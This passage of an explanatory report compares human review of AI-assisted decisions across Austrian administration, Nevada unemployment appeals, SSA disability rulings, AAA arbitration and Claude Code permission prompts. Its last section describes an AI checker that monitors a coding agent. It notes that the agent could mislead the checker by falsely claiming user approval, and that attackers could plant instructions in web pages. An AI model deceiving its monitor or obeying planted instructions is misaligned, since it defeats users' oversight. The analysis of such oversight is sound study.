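It will work best for people who can tell that something is wrong. A household that gets a bill for twice the usual fee will notice. Someone whose subsidy is €80 too low because the software misread a form may not, and nobody will object to a subsidy they shouldn't have received. An objection also cancels the whole ruling, so a person who objects because her subsidy is too low seems to risk going without it until an official decides.

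Austria relies on its own checks to catch errors of that last kind. Officials must look at a sample of the rulings, and the authority can cancel or change a ruling on its own initiative within two months. Under the notes, each authority chooses the size of its sample, whereas German tax offices at least work with a set percentage.

*Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (APA-OTS, 2026) reports that Süleyman Zorba, a Green member of parliament, objected that the two-month power undermines legal certainty. The digital rights group epicenter.works adds that citizens get two weeks to find an error while the authority gets two months. Officials need some such power, because sampling would be rather pointless if they couldn't correct what they found. But that doesn't explain why citizens should have less time than the authority that built the system, and the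 law could easily give them longer.

### The dispute over where to automate

The government argues for the bill mainly on grounds of speed and service. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples and promised clear limits. Austria's Economic Chamber also supported the bill as a way to handle simple, standardised mass procedures (WKÖ, 2026).

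If the law covered only those, it would probably have met less resistance. epicenter.works points out that it doesn't exclude asylum or social assistance, and that it also lets Austria's 2,092 municipalities choose what to automate in their own affairs. Zorba similarly complained that authorities, not parliament, decide where automation happens. The suitability test offers some protection, but the body that applies it may be the one hoping to save staff time. In Germany, section 35a doesn't let an authority automate a discretionary power just because it considers the task suitable.

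Other critics worry about the kind of software used. Veit Dengler, an independent member of parliament, wanted the law to treat generative AI separately from ordinary automation. Supporters played down the difference. Wolfgang Gerstl of the governing ÖVP said that no decision would simply be left to an AI. But section 18a permits rulings that no official reads before they go out, and the government's notes discuss machine learning at length. ÖRAK, the Austrian bar, warned of a creeping transfer of decisions to computer programs. Klagsverband (2026), an association that fights discrimination cases, complained that the draft left unclear whether it covered systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. The final notes still contain little on this beyond a statement that the AI Act applies.

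epicenter.works also cites hallucination rates of 17–33% for specialised legal AI. That range matches tests of products from 2024, and newer models make fewer such errors, so it is a poor guide to what an Austrian authority would buy today. The group's demand that a person make the final decision as a rule needs more support as well. Its most serious example is British. In July 2026 a tribunal judge found that the Home Office had refused asylum to a woman who had fled forced child marriage, citing a policy document that appears never to have existed, and the judge suspected an AI hallucination. Presumably a caseworker was responsible for that refusal. A final human decision didn't help her, because apparently nobody had tried to open the document.

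## Benefit appeals in the United States: checking a whole AI draft or a list of known defects

Nevada's unemployment agency had trouble with wrong legal references while testing a Google model that drafts rulings on benefit appeals. The model writes the whole ruling, and a state employee checks all of it. At the Social Security Administration (SSA), the federal agency that pays disability benefits, people instead wrote the decisions, and a tool named Insight flagged about 30 kinds of defect for them.

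### From a hearing to a draft ruling

Suppose a cook in Reno quits after an argument about her shifts, and the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR) refuses her unemployment benefits. If she appeals, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing where she and the restaurant give evidence. Before the AI tool was introduced, the referee reviewed the evidence after the hearing, found the relevant law and wrote a decision within 30 days.

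Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* and Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* describe how the new process works:

1. The referee holds the hearing over Zoom, and software transcribes it.
2. The model receives the transcript and the documents in the case. It can also search a database of Nevada unemployment law and earlier appeals.
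3. It recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim, and drafts a ruling with reasons.
4. The referee checks the findings and the sections of law that the draft cites. A referee who agrees signs the ruling. One who disagrees revises it, and DETR investigates the discrepancy.

The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reports that two state workers are involved but doesn't specify what each one checks. If the second only rereads a draft the first approved, the second check may add little.

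The referee has a great advantage over the officer in New South Wales who approved 7,386 names from a summary. "They were there," Carl Stanfield, DETR's head of IT, told Route Fifty. If the draft states that the cook never complained to her manager, the referee may remember hearing that she did.

This helps less with the law. Stanfield said the model can find a provision the referee has never seen, and the referee then simply verifies that it is the right one. That check takes a few minutes, but ruling out a better section can mean redoing the research the tool is supposed to save.

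Courts defer to referees on the facts, though, as Elizabeth Carmona, a lawyer at Nevada Legal Services, told Gizmodo, so they are better placed to correct mistakes of law than mistakes of fact. If the referee signs a ruling that contains an invented fact, the cook may be unable to get it overturned. The referee's check therefore matters most on the facts, which are also what the referee knows best.

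### Nine rulings out of ten

DETR began working with Google in September 2023 and hoped to use the tool the following summer. State officials approved the contract in August 2024. It required the model's decisions to be correct 90% of the time, as judged by state workers. When DETR tested the tool on old appeals, the tool sometimes cited the wrong Nevada law or failed to use all the documents. Christopher Sewell, the agency's director, said that DETR had fixed both problems but that teaching the model to rule accurately was taking "a lot longer than we thought". By March 2026 the project's total price was $2.6 million, according to The Nevada Independent, and the launch was still some weeks away.

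Unused documents are harder for a referee to notice, because a ruling that leaves out a doctor's letter may still read well. The referee has to remember the letter or go through the list of documents to notice the omission.

At 90% accuracy, as many as one draft in ten is still faulty, and the referees have to catch it. If they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, as the physicians in the patient-message experiment did on average, nearly seven rulings in every hundred would go out wrong. Referees should do better because they attended the hearing, but nobody has published a measurement of how many faulty drafts they miss.

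It's also hard to say whether Nevada's 90% is an improvement without knowing how often its referees are right on their own. In *Evaluation as Due Process*, a Stanford-led study, Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025) report that barely half of US states meet federal quality guidelines when they decide unemployment claims. They want contracts for such tools to require a comparison between the AI and the people who do the work now.

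The Nevada Independent's *Wrong answers, faster*, a 2026 opinion piece, describes the tool as already rolled out. DETR doesn't appear to have published any results since then, and its earlier claims are hard to interpret because they predate the reported launch. In May 2025 Stanfield said the process was four times faster and the appeals backlog was "pretty much caught up". Nevada DETR's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), an award entry, claims an equivalent cut in turnaround of "up to 75%" but gives no supporting data. It also cites validation by the Department of Justice, presumably meaning the Department of Labor, which oversees state unemployment insurance.

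The tool can't have cleared most of the backlog, because the number of appeals waiting at DETR fell from more than 40,000 in 2023 to fewer than 5,000 by September 2024, one month into the contract with Google.

### Does a careful check leave any saving?

The best-known comparison, three hours against five minutes, comes from June 2024, in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. DETR has since given other figures:

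| Date | Referee working without AI | Model's draft | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 3 hours on average | 5 minutes | Not included |
| May 2025 | 15 minutes to a day | 2 minutes | 3–5 minutes |
| March 2026 | 10 minutes to several hours | 5 minutes | 10–30 minutes |

Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services told Gizmodo that the agency will get the savings it wants only if the review is "very cursory". State senator Skip Daly also doubted that the tool would save much if people still had to review its work.

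By the 2026 figures, a ruling would take a referee 15 to 35 minutes with the model, whether it takes 15 minutes or three hours without it. The model would therefore save no time on simple cases, but at least 80% on a three-hour ruling. Referees spend much of those three hours finding the law and writing the letter from scratch, and they can hand over that work without thinking any less about who should win.

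The longest cases are more worrying. Stanfield said a hearing can last up to five hours. At ordinary speaking and reading speeds, the transcript would take about three hours to read. A referee who spends 30 minutes on the check is therefore relying mostly on memory. That may be fine on the afternoon of the hearing, but not three weeks later.

DETR replies that a person reviews every ruling and that the AI doesn't make the final decision. It has also planned a committee to watch for hallucinations and bias, which would meet weekly while staff adjust the model and quarterly after the launch. The reply would be more persuasive if DETR published how often referees change a draft. If tests showed that 8% of drafts were wrong and referees changed only 2%, they would be missing most of the errors.

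Bryan Driscoll, the human resources consultant who wrote the opinion piece, fears that a referee who keeps rejecting drafts will be seen as a bottleneck. DETR could add to this pressure by investigating every disagreement. These investigations are a good way to find faults in the model, but they also make disagreeing with a draft more trouble than signing it.

Staff who distrust a tool can waste time by repeating its work. Ho and colleagues describe a program in Connecticut that helped public employees by preparing food-benefit renewals. Average waiting times for a decision went up, and officials thought poor training had probably made workers distrust the program and redo what it had done. In one state with such a program, some workers thought its requests for review were notes from a colleague who was shirking.

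The best evidence on time comes from a randomised trial in Colorado, which Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*. The AI drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers, not rulings. Eight adjudicators worked on old claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others, and produced 788 sets of questions. The tool saved an average of four seconds, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Quality reviewers who didn't know which drafts had AI help showed no clear preference. On harder claims, the time adjudicators spent editing cancelled out the time saved on the first draft.

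Yet all eight adjudicators called the tool useful. Reviewers also preferred questions from the model alone to those the agency had actually sent, by 54% to 31%, but they preferred the questions written without AI in the trial to the agency's too, by 56% to 26%. The participants may have been unusually skilled, or taken more care because they were being studied. A comparison with past work alone would have made the AI look responsible for an improvement that people also achieved without it. Nevada's claim of a fourfold speed-up rests on the same kind of comparison. The trial did use a small model from 2024, and a current one might well save more time.

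### How SSA made a list of its own mistakes

About 1,500 judges decide disability appeals at the Social Security Administration's hearing offices. A successful claimant typically receives about $270,000 over a lifetime, plus health coverage. In *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022) describe a process in which the judge told a decision writer what the decision should contain, the writer drafted it, and the judge reviewed the draft.

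At SSA, the judge had therefore settled what the decision should contain before there was a draft to agree with. In Nevada, the first definite outcome the referee sees may be the model's recommendation. DETR could follow SSA's sequence with little extra work by having referees note who should win, and which witnesses they believed, before they open the draft.

SSA took similar care with a model that estimated how likely each pending case was to succeed. The agency used the estimates to move promising cases up the queue but hid them from adjudicators to avoid influencing the outcome.

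The list of defects came from appeals. A claimant who loses can appeal to SSA's Appeals Council, which can send the case back to the judge (a remand). The Council's analysts used to describe what was wrong with a decision in free text, each in their own way. The Council then gave them an electronic form with a fixed series of questions, based on a decision tree with about 2,000 possible kinds of decision. The forms recorded why the Council and the federal courts had remanded cases, so staff could count the reasons and see which errors were common in each hearing office.

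Nearly all the errors were inadvertent. Adjudicators had adopted shortcuts that skipped a step but usually still led to an acceptable result. The Council also adopted a narrower definition of a good decision as one that is factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and in line with policy. This definition gave the developers of Insight a baseline for deciding what the tool should flag.

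One of Insight's flags warns that a draft may have used a rule for the wrong age group. SSA has tables, called the Grid Rules, that direct a finding of "disabled" or "not disabled" based on a person's remaining capacity for work, age, education and past jobs. Suppose a draft applies a rule for people aged 55 and over to a man of 53. When the writer clicks a button, Insight extracts the rule from the draft, looks up the man's date of birth in the case system and shows an alert because the two don't match. It doesn't suggest a fix, so the writer has to find out whether the error is a typo or a mistake that changes the result.

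This flag compares the draft with a record that the draft's writer may have misread, whereas the traffic lights in New South Wales repeated the tests that had selected the debtors. The flag works partly because SSA's decision template puts the same findings in the same order, so software can reliably locate each one.

SSA chose its questions from its record of mistakes, rather than choosing the ones that determine whether a judge may decide the case. The age flag, for example, concerns the merits.

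### What Insight has achieved

In early 2017, SSA first gave some of its appeals staff the option to use Insight. SSA found that the tool didn't slow them down, and a large majority of survey respondents found its feedback accurate and easy to interpret. SSA extended it to all appeals staff in late 2017 and to hearing offices in late 2018. In SSA's internal studies, users fixed more problems while drafting, recognised more of them on appeal and processed cases more efficiently.

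These are the agency's findings about its own tool. Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that formal evaluations of the tool's effect on accuracy and remands have been limited, citing a 2019 report by SSA's Inspector General. The appeals office's rise in productivity, from 94 cases per employee in 2009 to 161 in 2017, should not be attributed to Insight, because nearly all of it came before the full release and the office had also introduced performance targets and better training.

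SSA apparently still uses software of this kind. Magesh and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the agency "is using AI" to flag potential errors in disability decisions, but they didn't name Insight or describe its current version.

### Would the list work on AI drafts?

Insight was built to check drafts written by people. Some of its flags should work just as well on a model's drafts, because citing a rule for 55-year-olds in a 53-year-old man's case is an error whether a person or a model does it.

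The list as a whole won't carry over as easily, because SSA's came from the shortcuts of busy people and a model makes other mistakes. DETR's tests suggest that the first two entries on a Nevada list should be whether each cited section is the right law and whether the draft deals with every document. Software could check that each section exists and that the draft mentions each exhibit, so the referee would only have to judge whether the section applies and whether an omitted exhibit matters. DETR could add entries from its investigations of disagreements, much as SSA learned from remands, and a statistical rule could help choose among them.

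A list of known defects based on remands will contain few of the errors that lead to wrong awards, because remands come mostly from people who lost and appealed. The Council's remands also depend partly on who reviews the case. A list for AI drafts would go out of date quickly, because a new version of the model may make different mistakes.

An agency could also run the flags before anyone sees the draft and have the model correct the defects they find. This would save time, but a screen with no flags would then be as uninformative to the referee as the green lights were in New South Wales, and automation bias might lead the referee to take it as a sign that the draft is sound. The agency would still need somebody to read a random sample of rulings in full, as German tax officials do with returns, and add any new defects to the list.

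### Tasks reserved for public employees

Federal rules limit how states can divide this work. When Congress created unemployment insurance in 1935, it left hiring to the states, and there were soon reports of payments delayed for weeks and jobs given out as political favours. In 1939 Congress required the states to hire on merit. That requirement led to the merit-staffing rules, which reserve certain tasks for public employees whom the state selects for ability and protects from political pressure.

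A Department of Labor letter of January 2021, which Ho and colleagues quote, reserves four tasks for these employees:

- advising a claimant about their own eligibility
- analysing facts in order to decide eligibility or an employer's tax liability
- making that decision
- directly supervising people who do any of these things.

States have more flexibility over who does routine work, such as data entry that needs no discretion. The letter also forbids automated findings of fraud or overpayment, probably because of what happened in Michigan. From 2013 to 2015, the state used an automated system to accuse about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud, and a later analysis found that 93% of the system's fraud findings were wrong. In most cases, no human reviewed the finding before it took effect.

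Taken literally, the letter is a problem for Nevada because the model analyses the facts, even though a referee signs every ruling. But the department's 2012 handbook accepts that some states let computers decide certain issues from a claimant's answers without an adjudicator, provided the facts "lead to only one conclusion". Otherwise an adjudicator has to step in. This is close to the German rule that a machine may decide where the law leaves no discretion. The letter therefore seems to forbid a computer even to help with the analysis, while the handbook lets it decide some issues alone. Ho and colleagues call such guidance contradictory and argue that it leaves states to choose between breaking staffing rules and missing federal deadlines.

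Wisconsin faced this uncertainty during the pandemic. It used a Google model to clear holds on claims, and like the Canadian visa software, the model could approve but not refuse. State auditors reported projected error rates of 5.5% to 26.8%, depending on the week, although the head of the unemployment division said the model had made "no mistakes". The auditors advised the state to get written assurance from the Department of Labor that the model complied with the staffing rules.

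Some officials have responded to the uncertainty by insisting that a public employee make the final decision. A study for the federal food-benefits agency interpreted that programme's rules this way, although the regulation doesn't use the words "final decision". Ho and colleagues think the final decision is the wrong place to concentrate people. Someone who sees only finished outputs can't easily find a fault in the tool's design, and the claimant seems to get individual attention but receives little of it.

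They would rather have public employees help design and test the systems, audit random decisions, and take over complex cases and appeals. To allow this, they propose treating the facts as leading to "only one conclusion" whenever a rigorous evaluation shows that staff decide more accurately with AI than without it. That stretches the handbook's wording a long way. In their example, AI lowers the staff's error rate from 25% to 15%. That is a strong reason to use the tool, but it doesn't mean that the facts of any particular case allow only one answer, and about one decision in seven would still be wrong.

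Their division of work would also leave people directly responsible for appeals against AI-assisted decisions. Nevada has used generative AI to recommend first decisions on claims as well, so the cook in Reno could appeal an AI-assisted refusal and receive an AI-drafted ruling.

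## Arbitration: who checks which part of an AI-drafted award

Unlike the cook in Reno, a builder who takes a dispute to the American Arbitration Association (AAA) can refuse an AI-drafted ruling. In arbitration, a private alternative to a lawsuit, the parties agree to let an arbitrator decide their dispute and to accept the decision, called an award, as binding. The AAA, a US non-profit that organises such cases, has offered an "AI Arbitrator" for some construction disputes since 3 November 2025. The AI drafts the award and a human arbitrator signs it, but the parties check some of the AI's work first.

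### From a roofer's claim to a signed award

Suppose a roofer wants $30,000 from the owner of a warehouse for extra work. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and the description in the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the case runs like this:

1. The roofer files her claim online, agrees to the process and pays $2,500. The owner has ten business days to agree too. If he refuses, the AAA refunds her money, and if their contract calls for AAA arbitration, the case moves to the ordinary process.
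2. Each side submits its arguments and documents. The AI summarises them, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries.
3. The AI writes an account of the whole case, with a timeline, each side's position and the key issues. The parties can comment on it for the human arbitrator.
4. The arbitrator, whom the AI picks from the AAA's roster, edits the AI's summaries of the key issues. The AI then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
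5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it, and signs the final version.

Under the AAA's rules, the parties consent to have the AI make "a preliminary decision", which seems a fairer description of the tool than the AAA's claim that it doesn't decide cases on its own. The arbitrator at least works through the issues before seeing a draft award, whereas a Nevada referee may start from the model's recommended outcome.

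### What the parties can catch

The American Arbitration Association's launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), describes the parties as "the first level of human oversight". They are well suited to checking whether the AI has summarized their own submissions accurately. Suppose the roofer's claim depends on a text message in which the owner agreed to the extra work, but the AI writes in its summary only that she told him about it. An arbitrator could miss the mistake, but the roofer will probably see it at once, because she wrote the submission and has $30,000 at stake.

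She can also spot omissions, because she knows what she submitted. If the summary leaves out her photographs of rotten boards, she will notice.

Her interest in the result also biases her edits, and she may "correct" a fair summary of a weak argument to make the argument look stronger. The arbitrator therefore still has to compare the passages the parties dispute with the original documents, which is less work than comparing everything.

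The parties can't check how the AI uses what it has summarised, because they see neither its analyses of the key issues nor the draft award. If the AI summarises the text message correctly and then ignores it in the award, only the arbitrator can catch the error before the award is issued. The parties then have ten business days to request corrections, but only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

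A lot depends on how carefully the arbitrator reads. The American Arbitration Association (AAA)'s *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes the arbitrator responsible for finding and correcting the AI's errors. In the AAA's platform terms, *Digital Dispute Resolution Center* (2025), users accept that the AI may be wrong or biased and that the AAA doesn't monitor its output in real time. But the rules set no minimum for how much of the original file the arbitrator must read.

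The AAA has reason to keep the draft private, since the losing side would use it to argue the case again. It could still show both sides the draft's statement of facts, without the reasoning or the result, and ask whether anything is missing.

### Objections to jurisdiction, and cases the AI doesn't take

The AAA's rules for the AI Arbitrator have no procedure for objections to jurisdiction. The most basic objection hardly requires one, because an owner who thinks he never agreed to arbitrate can decline at the start. Only the AAA may interpret the rules, and it can remove a case that doesn't fit the platform. When the rules don't cover an issue, the AAA or the human arbitrator decides what to do.

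Other objections could come up later. For example, the owner might argue that the extra work falls under a different contract, which has no arbitration clause. The ALI Adviser's *Competence-Competence, Delegation, and the AAA/ICDR Rules* explains that arbitrators can rule on their own jurisdiction under the AAA's ordinary rules. On the AI platform, the owner would presumably include the objection in his submission, the AI would draft an answer, and the arbitrator would review it along with the rest. The rules don't reserve the question for a person, so the AAA isn't following the proposal to leave jurisdictional questions to people.

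The AAA restricts which cases the AI gets. Its rules exclude disputes with more than two parties, and it left cross-border cases for later. According to Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026), the tool is only for low-value construction cases without live witnesses or complex issues. These limits keep the AI from having to decide questions such as which of two witnesses is lying.

### Savings measured before the first award

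The AAA advertises decisions that are 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less. It already gave these figures in its October 2025 FAQ, where it attributed them to early testing. According to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), the tool had not produced its first award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. Since then, the AAA doesn't appear to have published how many cases have been completed or how often arbitrators change the drafts.

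The AAA also gave Akin Gump a more ambitious projection, in which a case that normally takes 60 to 75 days would take 30 to 45. That 40–50% cut is about twice the advertised one and depends on the parties filing early. If both sides use the standard periods in full, they need 40 business days, or eight weeks, to agree and make their submissions, and each can request five more business days for each submission period. The comment period and up to a week for the award add to that, and a faster model would barely shorten the total.

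The fee also limits the human check. The $2,500 covers both the AAA's administration and the arbitrator's pay. At $400 an hour, even the whole sum would pay for only about six hours of an arbitrator's time.

### What a court checks in a finished award

If the owner loses and refuses to pay, the roofer can ask a court to enforce the award, and the owner can ask it to set the award aside. In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act lets judges set an award aside if the arbitrator exceeded their powers, engaged in misconduct or was biased. Judges generally can't examine the arbitrator's reasoning, as the law professor David Horton says in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

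Judges check most closely whether the parties agreed to arbitrate. In *First Options v. Kaplan* (1995), a firm that cleared stock trades wanted money from Manuel Kaplan, his wife and his investment company. The company had signed a document with an arbitration clause, but the couple had not signed it personally. The arbitrators ruled that they had power over the couple anyway and decided against them. The US Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves whether the parties agreed to arbitrate, unless there is clear and unmistakable evidence that the parties wanted arbitrators to decide that. The Kaplans had objected to the arbitrators' power over them, but arguing this before the arbitrators didn't count as agreeing to let them decide it.

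*Oxford Health v. Sutter* (2013) shows how little judges check once the parties have handed a question to an arbitrator. John Sutter, a paediatrician, claimed that the insurer Oxford Health had underpaid him and other doctors. His contract required arbitration and didn't mention class actions. Both sides let the arbitrator decide whether the contract allowed one, and he found that it did. The Supreme Court let his decision stand without endorsing it. The Court asked only whether he had even arguably interpreted the contract. Because he had, his reading held, "however good, bad, or ugly". The Court noted that it might have considered the question afresh if Oxford had argued that it was one for judges to decide.

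Courts usually let mistakes of fact stand too. Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Arbitrator Award Containing Clear Factual Error* describes an employer, VIP, that had settled some counterclaims, with each side to pay its own lawyers. The arbitrator overlooked this and awarded the employee legal fees without separating out the work on those counterclaims. VIP had objected to the fees but never reminded the arbitrator of the settlement, and the appeals court upheld the award. A roofer who approves a faulty summary could likewise be stuck with the resulting award.

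American lawyers still argue over whether an arbitrator's "manifest disregard" of the law can undo an award. In January 2026, the Supreme Court again declined to settle the question, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *The Supreme Court Again Declines to Clarify ‘Manifest Disregard’* (2026).

The New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing awards abroad, has a similar list. Under Article V, a court may refuse to enforce an award if the losing party proves one of these defects:

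- A party lacked legal capacity, or the arbitration agreement was invalid.
- The losing party had no proper notice or couldn't present its case.
- The award decides matters outside what the parties submitted.
- The choice of arbitrators or the procedure departed from what the parties agreed.
- The award isn't binding yet, or a court where it was made has set it aside.

A court may also refuse enforcement on its own initiative if its law doesn't allow arbitration of that kind of dispute, or if enforcing the award would violate public policy. Article V doesn't include mistakes of fact or law as grounds for refusal. Its grounds are therefore quite close to the short list of jurisdictional questions that the proposal would give to people, plus some questions about fair procedure. A judge can often answer these questions from the contract, the notices and the award, without the evidence file.

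### Invented citations in Quebec

A Quebec court has already used this kind of check against AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes the case, *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, as the first publicly reported one in which a court annulled an award over AI-generated reasoning. A care provider claimed about C$1.2 million from a health authority. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim for missing a 90-day deadline, citing legal sources that all turned out not to exist.

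The claimants first argued that such a short deadline was contrary to public policy. The judge rejected this because an error of law is not a ground for annulment. He accepted their second argument, that the arbitrator had breached the agreed procedure by delegating his task to AI. As the Commercial Litigation Blog explains, the parties were entitled to have the arbitrator they chose both decide the dispute and write the reasons. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* points out that this ground closely resembles the one in Article V about departures from the agreed procedure.

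Jeanniot says he wrote the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool for additional authorities, which he didn't check. If so, the AI may not have decided anything, and a new arbitrator may well find that the same deadline had passed. The judge also said that minor AI errors would not justify annulling an award. Still, looking up a few citations exposed a problem that might seem to fall outside a review of authority and procedure.

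Horton doubts that an American court would go as far over a hallucinated citation alone. In England, a party can lose the right to complain about a defect it could have discovered earlier with reasonable diligence. Mayer Brown warns that this rule may apply to an opponent's invented citations, because looking one up takes minutes, but not to those that first appear in the award. The parties in an AAA case would have no chance to look up citations that the AI added to the draft.

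### LaPaglia v. Valve

The first American case about an arbitrator's alleged use of AI ended without resolving the allegation. John LaPaglia, a consumer, lost an arbitration against Valve, which runs the PC game shop Steam. The AAA administered the arbitration under its ordinary process. In April 2025, LaPaglia petitioned a federal court in California to set the award aside (LaPaglia, 2025, *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*).

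The contract gave the power to decide to "a neutral arbitrator", who had to supply written reasons. LaPaglia argued that an arbitrator who let AI do this exceeded his powers, just as if he had handed the case to another person. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reprints much of this argument. LaPaglia also objected that the arbitrator had consolidated claims without consent.

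The evidence that AI had drafted the award was thin. The award stated, without a source, that the gaming platform Roblox had done well with horror elements, though nobody had mentioned this in the arbitration. A law clerk asked ChatGPT whether a person had written that paragraph and got the answer that AI probably had. Valve replied that this was one paragraph of a 27-page award, and that LaPaglia's own petition attributed a quotation to a case that didn't contain it. ChatGPT's answer is very weak evidence. The unsupported statements are better evidence that something went wrong, but people also include unproven claims in decisions.

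On 9 December 2025 the judge dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on the question about AI. The Federal Arbitration Act doesn't by itself give federal courts power over such petitions, and the judge could not base jurisdiction on the underlying dispute, according to LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026). The amount at stake was also below the $75,000 needed for a dispute between citizens of different states. Law360's *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025) lists nothing after the dismissal, so the award apparently stands. A state court could in principle hear the argument, but the deadlines for challenging awards are short.

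LaPaglia's argument would be weaker against the AI Arbitrator, because both parties agree to an AI draft. They also agree to have a human arbitrator review it, so a party could complain that the arbitrator had signed without reading it. This would be hard to prove, because the parties never see the draft and can't tell whether the arbitrator changed anything. Under the AAA's rules, they also promise not to call the arbitrator or AAA staff to testify.

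### What consent justifies

Judges reviewing government agencies also leave many questions alone, but agencies get their power from statutes, while an arbitrator gets it from the parties' contract. Two building firms may sensibly prefer a quick and final answer to a slower one that is more often right, because both face the risk of a mistake and both save time and legal fees. A judge who reheard the merits would take away the speed and finality they had bargained for.

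This reasoning works only if the parties made the bargain and got the process they agreed to, so judges check both. In *Sutter*, Justice Samuel Alito agreed with the result but doubted that the arbitrator's decision could bind the other doctors in the class, because they had never agreed to let this arbitrator decide whether the contract allowed a class action.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to the debtors in New South Wales or the cook in Reno. Nobody asked them whether they would accept more errors in return for a faster decision, and the agency gets much of the saving. Having humans check only authority and procedure in their cases needs another justification, such as good evidence that the software gets the merits right or an easy way to get a new decision from a person.

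A California law signed on 30 September 2026 bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI, and the section has no exception for parties who consent (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574*, 2026). Puri (2026), in *AI in ADR*, argued that an earlier draft would make the AI Arbitrator virtually unusable in the state. Legislators later removed a sentence against delegating tasks that could influence a decision, which gives the AAA some room to argue that its tool only assists. But the AAA will have to explain why a "preliminary decision" isn't part of the decision-making process. Horton thinks a complete ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law.

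Consent will matter more if the AAA extends the tool to consumer and employment cases, as Bloomberg Government reports it expects to. Companies write most of those contracts, and few customers read the arbitration clause. Under the current rules, a respondent whose contract merely requires AAA arbitration can still decline the AI process after a dispute arises. The rules are less clear about contracts that name the AI Arbitrator, and a company that wanted cheaper arbitrations could add that wording to its contracts.

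## Coding agents: users asked to authorise each action

A coding agent is an AI program that reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands on the user's computer. Many coding agents stop to show a permission prompt, a request that the user approve one action before it runs. Users may have to hand over authority this way hundreds of times a day, whereas two firms that agree to arbitrate hand it over once, in a contract. The prompt is an unusually pure question of jurisdiction, because it only concerns whether the agent may take the action, and the user can judge the quality of the code later.

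When a user clicks "yes", the click itself gives the coding agent authority to act, even if the user hasn't read the request. A judge, by contrast, determines whether an agency already had authority. The user's "yes" can't be false, but they might not have given it if they had understood the command, so researchers who study permission prompts have to decide what to count as a mistake.

### How Claude Code gets permission

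A developer might ask Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to correct the date on a company's invoices. The product's documentation, *permission modes*, describes a Manual mode in which the agent stops before most actions that edit files, reach the network or run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). The developer sees the command and approves or refuses it. Developers can also write rules to always allow, block or ask about certain commands.

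Manual mode used to be the standard setting. In March 2026 Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative, and in August the company made it the default for individual and team plans. It is now the default on every plan. In auto mode a permission checker, which is a separate AI model, approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place. Each action goes through these steps until one of them settles it:

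1. The user's own rules apply first, with some exceptions. Auto mode suspends rules that would let the agent run almost anything.
2. The agent may read files and edit those in the project folder, apart from some protected ones.
3. The checker reviews nearly everything else, including most shell commands.
4. If the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for another way to do the job.

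The checker reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, except simple lookups. It doesn't read the agent's comments on its own actions, or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent could otherwise persuade the checker to make a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already agreed. An attacker could also plant instructions in a web page.

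The checker is supposed to test whether the user authorised an action, which is a narrower question than whether the action would help. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the code) doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them. To allow a blocked action, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, and the approval normally applies only once.

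Users can set preconditions too. If the developer writes "wait until I review before deploying", the checker blocks any deployment until the developer lifts the condition. The agent can't lift it by concluding that the review is over. A person decides whether the precondition has been met, much as the Fines Act in New South Wales required an officer to be satisfied. But the condition exists only in the conversation and can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation to save space, so a written rule that blocks deployment is safer.

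Auto mode pauses once the checker has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the user then gets ordinary prompts until they approve one. An "always ask" rule also produces a prompt. Otherwise the agent mostly carries on alone. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

### One dangerous command among the routine ones

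Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that compared the checker with people before Anthropic changed the default. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. They answered permission prompts while working in a test environment. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

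The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic's counts give the following breakdown:

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column shows how much a person adds to the checker. Testers caught only six, or about 5%, of the 116 dangerous commands that the checker allowed. They rarely made up for the checker's misses, though people and software can sometimes do this for each other.

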